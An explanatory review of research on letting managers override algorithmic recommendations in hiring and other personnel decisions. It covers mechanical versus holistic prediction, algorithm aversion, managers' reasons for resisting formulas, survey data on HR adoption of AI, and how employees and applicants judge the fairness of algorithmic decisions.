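# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in hiring and other personnel decisions, and its effect on adoption

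## What does it mean to override an algorithm in a personnel decision?

A personnel decision is a decision about a person's work: whether to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss them, how to rate them, or what to pay them. Employers now make many of these decisions with an algorithmic recommendation, which is a score, ranking or proposed decision that a fixed rule or trained model produces for a human decision-maker. The decision-maker can usually depart from the recommendation, and any departure is an override, whether it changes a score by one point or rejects the recommendation entirely. An arrangement has a "human in the loop" when someone can review and change the recommendation before it takes effect.

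The employer chooses the tool and decides who may overrule it. A manager or recruiter reads the output and makes the decision, and the employee or applicant is affected by the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe hiring systems in which an ordinary recruiter may only assess a candidate, while a human resources administrator may also waive a requirement or authorise an exception. A company can therefore have a human in the loop who reads applications but cannot override the algorithm.

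The simplest tool is a weighted sum. The employer multiplies each test score or rating by a weight that reflects its importance, adds the results and ranks people by the total. The weights may come from a statistical analysis of past employees, from published research or from an expert's opinion. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, count even equal weights as an algorithm. A trained model does much the same with weights or rules that a computer has estimated from past cases.

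Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can read a résumé without anyone first turning it into numbers. Roy and colleagues gave four such models 210 résumés for 14 job roles and asked for verdicts in six forms: pass or fail, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, an assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés affected the choice. The form of the verdict also limits how a recruiter can override it, since a recruiter can change a score slightly but can only accept or reverse a "fail".

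HR departments use AI most in recruiting. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, reports that 27% of organisations use it for this. Résumé screening and matching are among the most common tasks. SHRM's 2026 research drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals (House, 2026, *The State of AI in HR in 2026*).

### Why an employer would want a formula

Suppose an employer has a test score, a personality measure and an interview rating for every applicant, and needs to combine them into one prediction. In holistic prediction, a person combines the information in their head, alone or in a meeting. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines it in the same way for everyone. Older writings call these methods "clinical" and "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction. They differ only in how the information is combined, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression once the interviewer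 has written it down as a number.

The psychologist Paul Meehl popularized the comparison of human judgment with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By then, about 20 studies had compared the two, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The formula did as well or better in all of them, after correction of a statistical error in one. In a 1943 study, for example, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using aptitude tests, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form, a preliminary interviewer's notes and their own interview with each student. A formula using only an aptitude test and the high-school record predicted grades as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

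By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies comparing the predictions of human judges with those of a formula, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole to success in training and employment. The formula won in 64, the two methods were about even in 64, and the judges won in 8. They counted a win when the gap in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. In most of the studies the judges had all the information the formula used and more, so if anything the comparison favored them.

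That tally mixes many fields, but an employer needs to know how large the difference is in hiring. The usual measure is predictive validity, the correlation between predictions and later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome for workers or students.

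| Outcome predicted | Samples | Formula, best weights | Formula, weights reused on new people | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The formula has two columns because weights always fit the sample used to estimate them a little too well. The first column estimates what the best possible weights would achieve, and the second what an employer gets by estimating weights once and applying them to the next applicants. An employer who keeps refining the weights should get a result between the two.

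Kuncel and colleagues stress that, for job performance, a validity of .44 is an improvement of more than 50% over .28. With reused weights the improvement falls to 43%, which is still large. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, someone predicted to be above average has about a 65% chance of performing above average at a validity of .44, compared with 59% at .28 and 50% by chance. The advantage disappears for advancement under the stricter estimate, and the training result is based on only 188 people.

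Kuncel and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy mainly to inconsistency. A judge gives past achievements great weight for one applicant and little for the next. Such departures could carry insight, but the research they review finds that judges add little or nothing beyond what a formula already captures. Even a formula that applies the average weights behind a judge's own past judgments predicts better than the judge did. Kuncel and colleagues allow that experts sometimes see something real, but they think the errors that come with these insights outweigh the benefit. An override is the kind of case-by-case departure they have in mind.

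How far this applies to current software is less clear. The formulas in the meta-analysis were mostly regressions (which estimate the best weights from data) and plain sums or averages, and their inputs were tests, interviews and assessment exercises, not résumés. For language models, "validity" also tends to mean something else. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started from 186 real job descriptions, used software to write a résumé that met each one's requirements, and then made better and worse versions by adding or removing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better résumé in 96% of pairs. This measures how well the model reads résumés when the right answer is fixed in advance, so it can't be compared with a validity of .44. A model that chose correctly every time could still predict job performance no better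 than résumés allow.

### Five ways to override, with two candidates

In a hypothetical vacancy with two applicants, scores are standardised so that 0 is the average for applicants and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above it.

| Input | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Interview | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
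| Weighted total | | 0.45 | 0.54 |

A's total is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.45, and B's is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.54. The formula therefore recommends B, but the manager prefers A.

If the employer allows free output adjustment, the manager can change the result to anything without changing the calculation. Raising A's score by 0.1, to 0.55, is enough to get A hired. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants use a statistical model's forecasts of students' test scores as much or as little as they liked when making their own. The literature calls this procedure clinical synthesis. Neumann and colleagues class it as holistic prediction because a person makes the final judgment in their head, using the formula's result as one more piece of information. They cite a 1987 survey of 163 industrial psychologists, in which 41.8% combined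 information this way and 2.5% relied on a formula alone.

Bounded adjustment limits the changes people can make, for example by capping their size. Dietvorst and colleagues let people move each forecast by at most 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. A cap may restrain managers less than it seems to. If A's total is 0.45 and B's is 0.54, a manager who may move each total by up to 0.05 can raise A to 0.50 and lower B to 0.49, which gives A the job. With a cap of 0.04, B would still get it.

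The limit can also apply to the number of cases. In another of their conditions, people could overrule the model on 10 of 20 students, by any amount. An employer that caps the size of changes still lets a manager sway every close decision, while one that caps their number lets a manager move a favourite from the bottom of the list to the top, though not often.

In process adjustment, the manager changes the calculation instead of its result. Suppose the manager argues that ability matters more than the interview and resets the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A now totals 0.60 and B 0.44. A smaller change would also put A ahead, such as raising the ability weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and taking the difference from the interview. The new weights apply to every other applicant too, so the manager cannot favour A without also favouring everyone who has similar scores. That protection is lost if the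 weights can differ from person to person. In *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2020) had students predict the grades of five applicants, using either one set of weights for all five or a separate set for each. Only the first method still counts as mechanical prediction, because the second has no common rule.

The bluntest form of override is an all-or-nothing choice between the algorithm and one's own judgment. *Blame the machine?*, an experiment run in Germany in 2018, gave 288 graduate students and young professionals this choice to see whether they would hand decisions about promoting or dismissing staff to an algorithm. Practitioners often say that they avoid such a choice because they "use both" methods, but Grove and Meehl answer that this works only when the methods agree. If the formula and the manager pick different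 candidates for one job, one of the two picks has to be rejected.

Despite their results, Kuncel and colleagues did not expect employers to give up expert judgment. They proposed that experts start from the formula's score, make only limited changes, and write down the reason for each so that someone can later check whether the changes helped.

The totals of A and B are only 0.09 apart, which is weak evidence that B would do the job better. Reversing their order therefore does the employer little harm on average, though it does cause one applicant to lose the job. A manager who may make only small adjustments can change the outcome only in close cases like this one. But if the adjustments all help people from a certain university, for example, the reversals together form a pattern that no single one would reveal.

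### Adoption, uptake and adherence

Whether the right to override makes people "accept" algorithms depends on what "accept" means, and studies often conflate three meanings. Adoption is an organisation's decision to introduce an algorithm, uptake is an individual's choice to use it when it is available, and adherence is how closely the final decisions follow its recommendations.

Surveys of employers measure adoption, but a firm can have software that its managers do not use. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports a survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, which counts a tool as adopted if the manager's firm provides it. By that measure, 40% of managers in France, 27% in Italy and 11% in Japan had software that evaluates workers' performance, and such tools were very common only in the United States. Among firms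 without them, the leading reason was cost, which an experiment on override can reveal little about.

Experiments measure uptake or adherence, and sometimes neither. In their 2020 study, Neumann and colleagues measured intention by asking students how willing they would be to use each procedure. The students only imagined the procedure in which a model made predictions they could not change. Dietvorst and colleagues define "use" as the weight a person gives to the algorithm's forecast, which is a form of adherence, but their best-known result is about uptake, namely how many people chose the model when they could adjust it. They report the two separately, which is necessary because a person can choose the model and then alter most of its forecasts. A person can also stay close to the forecasts without having chosen the model. Participants who could use the forecasts freely never had to choose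 it, but they saw its number before giving their own and may have stayed near it for that reason.

Whether a manager appears to follow an algorithm can depend on how adherence is measured. A manager who reviews the algorithm's total scores for 20 applicants, accepts 19 and raises one by 0.1 has changed the scores by an average of 0.005, which looks like near-perfect adherence. But if there is only one vacancy and the change moves that applicant into first place, the manager has rejected the algorithm's recommendation. A study that reports average deviations and one that reports who got the job could therefore describe the same manager in opposite terms.

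Whether more adherence is better depends on whether the recommendation was right. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion when people prefer human judgment even though the algorithm is at least as accurate, and automation bias when people follow an automated recommendation too readily, including when it is wrong. A manager can also show selective adherence, following recommendations that suit a wish or a stereotype and rejecting others. An average adherence rate can hide this pattern completely.

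## Why do managers and recruiters resist algorithmic support?

People who favor letting managers override an algorithm usually argue that accurate formulas exist, that managers refuse to use them, and that managers would be more willing if they could change the result. But a firm may also lack a formula because nobody there knows how to build one or because the software costs too much, and an override helps with neither. So it matters whether managers' resistance is the main obstacle, and what exactly they resist.

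### The reasons managers give

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 323 people who had taken part in at least five hiring decisions in the previous two years. The first survey had 93 respondents, nearly all German, about half of them from a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based hiring. The second had 230, mostly Americans, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In both surveys, more than four in five respondents relied mostly on holistic methods, usually in a team discussion. Respondents who did not always use a formula chose their reasons for not doing so from a list and could pick as many as applied.

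| Reason for not always using a formula | First survey (86 people) | Second survey (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Some information can't or shouldn't become a number | 35% | 18% |
| No formula is available | 30% | 16% |
| Colleagues, supervisors or others don't accept it | 24% | 28% |
| A formula plus my own judgment works best | 21% | 23% |
| I don't believe a formula decides better | 20% | 25% |
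| A formula would make the workforce less diverse | 20% | 13% |
| Using my own judgment is my professional duty | 16% | 23% |
| A formula restricts my autonomy | 9% | 23% |
| A formula lowers my professional status | 3% | 23% |

Neumann and colleagues write in their summary that the two most common reasons were that no formula was available and that other people would not accept one. The table supports this only loosely. Unavailability ranked second in the first survey and well down the list in the second. Pooling the two samples would put other people's objections first, at about 27%, and unavailability at about 21%. The exact order means little, though, because the margins of error are wide, roughly ten percentage points either way for the top reasons in the first survey and seven in the second.

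Neumann and colleagues have good reason to trust the first survey more. Participants read an explanation of holistic and mechanical prediction, then classified three invented hiring cases as one or the other, or said they could not tell. In the first survey, 43% got all three right, compared with 7% in the second. Random answers would all be right about 4% of the time. In the second sample, 70% got at least one right, which is also what random answers would produce. Among those with a degree, 90% had said that their studies covered the distinction.

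Adding up three ratings is already a formula, so "no formula is available" is a weak reason for not using one. Neumann and colleagues point to research in which equal weights, or even random weights with the right sign, beat holistic prediction as long as the inputs were about equally valid. They suspect that managers imagine something much more complicated. In two focus groups with 21 members of the Dutch psychologists' association, some participants were surprised to learn that they could choose the weights themselves.

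The focus groups also raised objections that had little to do with attitude. One participant said a company may fill a particular post only once or twice a year, or less, which is too rarely to justify designing a formula and checking whether it predicts anything. Others said they had no time to look up how well each test predicts performance. Several people who knew nothing about formulas were open to trying one, and participants mainly asked for guidelines and training.

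Lack of awareness can keep organisations from adopting commercial AI in the first place. In a December 2025 SHRM survey, 67% of HR professionals whose organisations used no AI cited a lack of awareness of what it can do, such as not knowing where to start. Technical concerns such as accuracy, transparency and missing data followed at 49%, the preferences of the people HR serves at 42%, and lack of resources at 38%. Cost ranked first in the OECD's survey of managers. Employers that have already begun using AI often lack expertise. Chain Store Age's *Survey: Expertise Tops Concerns for HR Teams Implementing AI* reports that only 9% of respondents to a 2026 survey by Avature, which sells recruiting software, reported strong AI expertise across their organisation.

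SHRM's figures also show that HR professionals expect acceptance to be the main barrier to full automation. When asked to imagine that every technical problem had gone away, 72% still thought that something else would stop their department from being fully automated, and 87% of those named the preferences of applicants, employees and senior leaders. By contrast, organisations that use no AI mostly give more ordinary reasons for not using it.

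That leaves a sizeable minority whose reasons are about control, status or disbelief. Surveys are a poor way to study these reasons because few people will admit that they fear for their status, so psychologists have tested the suspected causes in experiments.

### Control, credit and blame

The first possible reason is loss of autonomy. *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices* (Nolan and Highhouse, 2014) reports two experiments, built around an imaginary vacancy, that tested whether a standardised procedure makes people expect less autonomy and whether restoring some autonomy makes them less reluctant to use it. The work seems to have grown out of a doctoral dissertation that Highhouse supervised, *Basic Psychological Need Fulfillment and User Resistance*, in which 555 working adults read about a vacancy and received instructions for finding the best-qualified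 applicant.

Neumann and colleagues summarize this line of research as showing that people are more willing to use a formula they designed themselves than one prescribed to them. This is evidence for process adjustment, since participants set the weights and then let the formula run, but it doesn't show that people want to change the result afterwards. The participants also only stated what they would do about a hypothetical job.

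A second explanation is that managers worry about how others see them. If a manager follows a formula and the new employee does well, colleagues may credit the formula. Meehl suggested in 1986 that professionals resist decision aids partly from fear of "technological unemployment", meaning that using the aid makes them look replaceable. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016) tested this with practitioners in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*. The practitioners recognised that standardised procedures change how much control others think they have over hiring. The more they worried about what this did to the perceived value of their job, the less they intended to use the procedures. Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020) conclude more generally that people who hire pursue their own wants, such as autonomy and power, as well as the employer's goals.

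Managers' fear of looking replaceable seems to have some basis. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. The fear may also explain why, in the first of Neumann and colleagues' surveys, only 3% said that a formula would lower their status but 24% said that people around them would not accept one. A manager with this fear could honestly give the second answer.

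An override might ease this fear, but only if colleagues know that the manager can change the result and so still makes the decision. Neither Nolan and colleagues nor Neumann and colleagues tested this.

If managers get less credit for decisions made by an algorithm, they should also get less blame, and so be keen to hand over the unpleasant ones. Christian Maasland and Kristina Weißmüller tested this in *Blame the machine?*. They asked 288 participants to imagine being the chief information officer of a large company and to predict how well ten software engineers would do as consultants, using eight pieces of information about each. Some participants were told that the highest scorers would be promoted, the others that the lowest scorers would be dismissed. All could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm.

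Only 23% of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 25% in the dismissal group and 21% in the promotion group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.34, so the odds of delegating a dismissal could be anywhere from somewhat lower than those of delegating a promotion to more than double them. More importantly, participants faced no one who could blame them. They had only a chance of winning a gift voucher at stake, no engineer lost a job, and no one had to explain the decision to a dismissed colleague. The experiment therefore leaves open whether real managers would use an algorithm to avoid blame.

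### Watching the algorithm make mistakes

Maasland and Weißmüller found a much larger effect from letting participants see the algorithm's errors before choosing whether to use it. Some participants watched it predict ten engineers' scores and saw the true score next to each prediction. Of these, 15% chose the algorithm, compared with 30% of those who had not seen it work, even though it was about as accurate as the participants. Its predictions missed by an average of 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, and theirs by 20.7.

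The design copied one from the 2015 paper in which Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion". In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done from details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model built on the same data also made predictions. A quarter of the participants practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, a quarter saw the model's errors, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

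In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, which had between 206 and 1,036 participants each, people who had seen an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform them. This also happened when the alternative was another person's predictions instead of the participant's own. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Maasland and Weißmüller found the same thing in Germany, though the effect was about a third as large.

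This finding doesn't fit well with the idea of a general dislike of algorithms, since people were more willing to choose the model when they knew nothing about its results. It also suggests that a trial period meant to build managers' confidence in a formula could reduce it. Even at a validity of .44, a manager who checks a formula's "above average" predictions for job performance will find that about one in three are wrong, which is far worse than most people expect of a machine. Holistic predictions are wrong more often, but managers rarely keep a record of them. Neumann and colleagues note that people's accuracy fell in most of the studies where they learned how their predictions turned out.

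The effect may be weaker in hiring than in these experiments, where participants see the true score at once. A manager waits months to learn how a new employee is doing and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Most managers will therefore not see 15 clear errors in a row, and are more likely to remember one bad hire.

Dietvorst and colleagues then asked whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, and this research became the best-known argument for override. Education may be another remedy. In an experiment by Neumann and colleagues, a short video about the two methods increased both the use of a formula and the accuracy of predictions.

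### People as numbers

Many managers think that a formula misses something about a person. Dietvorst and colleagues trace this idea to several older writers. Robyn Dawes discussed the feeling that algorithms dehumanise people, as did Grove and Meehl, who also discussed the belief that a formula can't take account of an individual or of non-numerical information. Scott Highhouse's 2008 article on why employers cling to intuition stressed the related beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible and that people get better at it with experience. Someone who holds these beliefs may see every error a formula makes as a fault and expect an experienced recruiter to outperform it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most of these explanations came from anecdote.

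Neumann and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which HR professionals who liked to decide by feeling had a strong preference for holistic prediction. The first survey by Neumann's team found that 70% of respondents did not turn all their information into numbers. Focus-group members said that every case is different and that it is a psychologist's job to spot when to weigh information differently.

A formula can include an interviewer's good feeling about a candidate as a rating, which answers part of the objection. But the interviewer loses the freedom to give that feeling more weight for some candidates than for others. Kuncel and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to this freedom, while the focus-group participants saw it as the core of their expertise.

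Language models can read a résumé or an interview transcript as text, so the objections "I can't quantify it" and "no formula is available" lose much of their force, but recruiters have others. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reviews earlier studies of recruiters and lists worries about inaccurate data, opaque systems and the loss of judgment in context, alongside a hope that AI would reduce bias. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports that recruiters who work with generative AI complained about inconsistent or wrong evaluations of candidates and marketing that promised too much, though AI also helped them notice details they had overlooked. The older research on formulas never had to consider the complaint about inconsistency, because a weighted sum always gives the same score for the same inputs.

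### Is personnel work special?

Miriam Gieselmann and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in Germany and the UK comparing managers' views of AI in HR with their views of AI in other departments. Three studies compared HR with finance, and the fourth compared it with marketing. The 2,025 participants, who all had management experience, read short descriptions of AI tools ranging from software that only monitors information to software that carries out decisions by itself. Lau describes the studies in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, written for a behavioral-science consultancy.

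In Lau's study, managers saw AI as riskier in HR than in other departments and were less willing to invest in it or use it there. In every department, acceptance dropped sharply when the tool acted without human review. CEOs and department heads answered similarly to other managers. Lau reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and participants were responding to descriptions of tools rather than tools they had used.

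The second result is the best evidence so far for keeping a person in charge. But the drop also appeared in finance and marketing, so it does not explain why managers are warier in HR. Gieselmann and colleagues suggest that personnel decisions seem to need empathy and involve sensitive personal data. If so, a right to override would remove one objection but not the other.

*Why Do Swiss HR Departments Dislike Algorithms in Their Recruitment Process?* (Revillod, 2024) offers some support for the point about data. Revillod surveyed 324 HR professionals in Switzerland, a group that earlier work, such as a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, had largely not studied. Respondents who worried more about privacy were more averse to hiring algorithms, especially in the private sector. So were those who felt threatened by AI or feared that it would stop them learning from their own experience.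 Age, gender, time with the organisation and rank made no difference. A single survey can't show whether the worry or the aversion came first. Neumann and colleagues did not include privacy in the list of reasons they offered participants, so their surveys were unlikely to reveal it.

### Evidence that people want algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of algorithm aversion in their 2019 paper *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. But Maasland and Weißmüller describe an experiment in which 130 business students discounted the same share-price forecast far more when it was presented as an algorithm's than as a person's.

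Logg and colleagues found that people generally relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. These limits matter more for hiring than the general result, because both apply to an experienced manager who compares a score with their own impression of a candidate.

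Managers do see advantages in formulas. In Neumann and colleagues' second survey, 219 people explained why they used a formula at least occasionally. Better prediction was a reason for 45% and ease of use for 37%, while 32% thought a formula was fairer than their own judgment and only 2% thought it was cheaper.

Current levels of use also make widespread refusal seem unlikely. In SHRM's survey, 39% of HR professionals said that their HR department had adopted AI, and another 7% expected it to do so in 2026. Adoption was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% in those with fewer than 100. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) quotes earlier SHRM figures of 26% for 2024 and 43% for 2025, so adoption may have fallen since, unless a change in the question explains the difference.

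Vendors report much higher numbers. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia in 2026. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% already used AI to conduct structured interviews, and 73% either did so or planned to within a year. Among the 500 British and Irish respondents, only 41% already used AI interviews, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. TechRadar's *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* reports from the same survey that 79% used AI somewhere in hiring.

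Greenhouse has an interest in reporting high numbers, but the two surveys also measure different things. SHRM's respondents answer for their organisations, and a small firm counts as much as a large one. Greenhouse surveys people who hire, many of whom probably work for large employers, which use AI more. A recruiter who pastes a résumé into a chatbot may also count as a user even though the company has not adopted any AI tool.

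Neither survey shows that managers now accept mechanical prediction. SHRM found that most of the common uses of AI in HR are routine tasks, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. A recruiter can use AI for these tasks and still choose the candidate by discussion. One SHRM respondent, when asked what should stay free of AI, named final candidate evaluations first.

### How managers come to ignore a tool their firm has bought

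The people who buy hiring software often do not use it. SHRM found that IT, legal departments and mixed teams lead most of the work of introducing AI, and that 52% of organisations give HR no direct or shared part in setting AI strategy. The buyer signs a contract to speed up hiring, and the recruiter gets a new column of scores, which the hiring manager may not even see. The purchase does not oblige the recruiter or the manager to give the scores any weight.

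Team decisions make it easier to set aside a score, because no one has to argue for it in the meeting. In Neumann and colleagues' first survey, four respondents wrote, without being prompted by the survey's list, that they did not always use a formula because others could veto its result in a group discussion. A manager who likes the formula may therefore not follow it, and the firm's records will look the same as if that manager had rejected it.

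Resistance can also vary with the stage of hiring. HR Dive reported on a November 2025 Greenhouse survey of 665 recruiters and hiring managers in the US. More than half of the recruiters had handed most screening to AI or applicant-tracking software. Among hiring managers, 70% said AI helped them make faster and better decisions, yet 68% said they were more involved in hiring than a year before, and 39% were holding more interviews in person. These results fit a division of labour in which software screens applicants and people choose whom to hire.

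Suppose 200 people apply for a post. The software ranks them and the recruiter sends the top six to a panel, or 3%, which is also the share of applications that Greenhouse says reach an interview. The panel meets all six without looking at the scores and hires the person it likes best. If its preferences are unrelated to the ranking, it will still pick the software's first choice about one time in six. The firm can truthfully report that every hire came from the algorithm's shortlist, even though the panel ignored the scores when choosing among the six and nobody questioned the other 194 rejections.

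Greenhouse recommends that a recruiter review the AI's scores before any candidate advances or is turned down. In this example, the recruiter would have to review 200 scores, most of them for people nobody will meet, and saving that time was a big reason for buying the software. The panel has only six candidates, so it has time to review their scores, but it ignores the scores.

Firms could find out whether managers follow recommendations by comparing each one with the final decision. Few seem likely to, since 56% of SHRM's respondents said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Outside researchers may not be able to tell either. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined recommendations from the vendor pymetrics, but its researchers did not know how hiring managers at pymetrics' client companies used them in their final decisions.

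## How do employees and applicants see a human with the final say?

Managers who want a right to override often worry about losing control over the decision. Employees and applicants never had that control, so they have less reason to mind a formula. They may even want one, since a formula leaves no room for favouritism. Whether they do depends largely on procedural justice, or how fair a decision process seems apart from its result. Someone who misses a promotion can believe that the best person got it and still resent how the company chose.

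Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, write that a process seems fair when it is consistent, free of personal bias and based on accurate information. An algorithm ought to meet the first two conditions, but Newman and colleagues suspected that people doubt the accuracy of its information. They note that Google's engineers rejected a proposal to let algorithms make hiring and promotion decisions, even though management could show that these were more efficient and just as accurate.

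### What people object to

Newman and colleagues call the objection "reductionism". People assume that an algorithm turns everything about them into numbers and can't account for how the facts fit together. A saleswoman whose figures fell while she was training three new colleagues would expect a manager to connect the two, and an algorithm to use only the figures.

In their first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either the division managers or an algorithm had chosen which half. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fairness of the managers' process at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21, and the gap was much the same for promotions and layoffs. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers, about 7.5 against 6, and gave just as much attention to things like hours worked, but less to leadership,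 attitude and potential. The belief that it gave less attention to those qualities accounted for part of the gap in fairness.

The gap was much smaller among real employees. Newman and colleagues emailed the staff of a large private university, who knew that personnel practices were about to change but not how. The 1,654 people who completed the survey read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated an "HR algorithm" at 3.35 for fairness and an "HR team" at 3.52, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation in the online experiment. Ratings differed somewhat more between processes that looked at numbers such as hours worked (3.30) and those that looked at qualities such as leadership (3.58). Describing the algorithm as one that considered leadership didn't close the gap with the team. These employees were judging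 a change that could plausibly affect them, so their answers are probably the better guide to what an employer would see, although only about one in six of those invited took part.

Applicants also want a chance to make their case. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, lists the opportunity to perform among the criteria applicants use to judge a selection procedure, along with job relevance, consistency, explanation and respect. That opportunity may not be enough if only an algorithm evaluates what people say. Newman and colleagues described to 197 students a yearly performance review in which employees could record a video explaining their results and difficulties. Either a manager or an algorithm evaluated the video along with performance data, which were the same in both cases. The students rated the manager's review as fairer (4.35 versus 3.87)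 and agreed more strongly that the algorithm would reduce them to a number.

Another complaint is opacity, and explaining the decision seems to help. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having a rather unpleasant interview and being rejected by email. Either a human recruiter or an AI chat agent had interviewed them and chosen who went through to the next round. Half of the emails explained that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field and had worked in senior management.

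On a five-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the process at 1.70 when the AI rejected them without a reason and at 2.10 when it gave one. For the human recruiter, the ratings were 2.12 and 2.32. Participants thus rated an AI that gave a reason about as fair as a human who didn't, and their ratings of the outcome, their personal treatment and their willingness to recommend the company followed a similar pattern. All the ratings were low, as expected after a bad interview and a rejection. A human couldn't change the AI's choice in any version of the experiment, so it didn't test whether a reviewer would have helped more than a reason.

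Not everyone objects to algorithms, however. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) cites a 2020 study in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee. It also cites a 2021 study in which public employees saw algorithms as fairer for simple tasks and people as fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify, which fits the idea of reductionism quite well.

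### Who would workers rather be judged by?

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, gave people a choice that affected their pay, rather than a questionnaire. They recruited 744 people in the US to act as workers and 754 to act as managers. Each worker spent two minutes on pattern puzzles, two minutes counting zeros in grids, and two minutes on a "job task" that mixed the two. Workers then chose whether an algorithm or one of the managers would compare them with another worker and hire one of the two. The worker who was hired earned an extra 50 pence.

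Both the manager and the algorithm knew only a worker's gender and scores on the puzzles and the counting. The managers had also seen the full results of 20 other workers. The algorithm was a regression formula estimated from at least 200 workers:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × counting + 2.6, minus 0.35 if the worker is a man

A woman who gets 4 puzzles and 6 grids right scores 0.33 × 4 + 0.39 × 6 + 2.6 = 6.26, and a man with the same results scores 5.91. With one more correct puzzle he would score 6.24, so the formula would still hire her. The formula deducts 0.35 points from men because women did slightly better on the job task than men with the same earlier scores. The algorithm picked the better worker in 67% of pairs, and the managers did so in 56%.

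Even so, only 47% of workers chose the algorithm. When Dargnies and colleagues took gender out of the formula and told the workers, the share rose to 59%. Workers had only the description to go on, so the description must have persuaded them. The managers still knew each worker's gender, and the algorithm may have appealed to workers partly because it alone didn't use that information.

Men and women responded alike, although the original formula favoured women. Few workers seem to have guessed this. On average, they expected men to make up 52% of the algorithm's hires and 56% of the managers', but both hired more women than men. Removing gender took away an advantage for women but barely affected the formula's overall fit. The formula explained 43.6% of the variation in job scores with gender and 42.7% without it. But gender often decided the outcome in the experiment, because the researchers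 had paired workers with similar scores. The formula with gender chose women 85% of the time, although the better worker was a woman in only 63% of pairs.

Showing workers the formula, including the deduction for men, had no clear effect, and 51% chose the algorithm. This seems to conflict with the Austrian result, but applicants may care more about an explanation of their own rejection, which an email can give, than about a formula that explains how the system works in general.

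Workers chose partly out of self-interest. Those more confident in their performance chose the algorithm more often, as did those who expected it to favour their gender more than the managers would. But only about half chose the decision-maker more likely to hire them, which is no better than chance.

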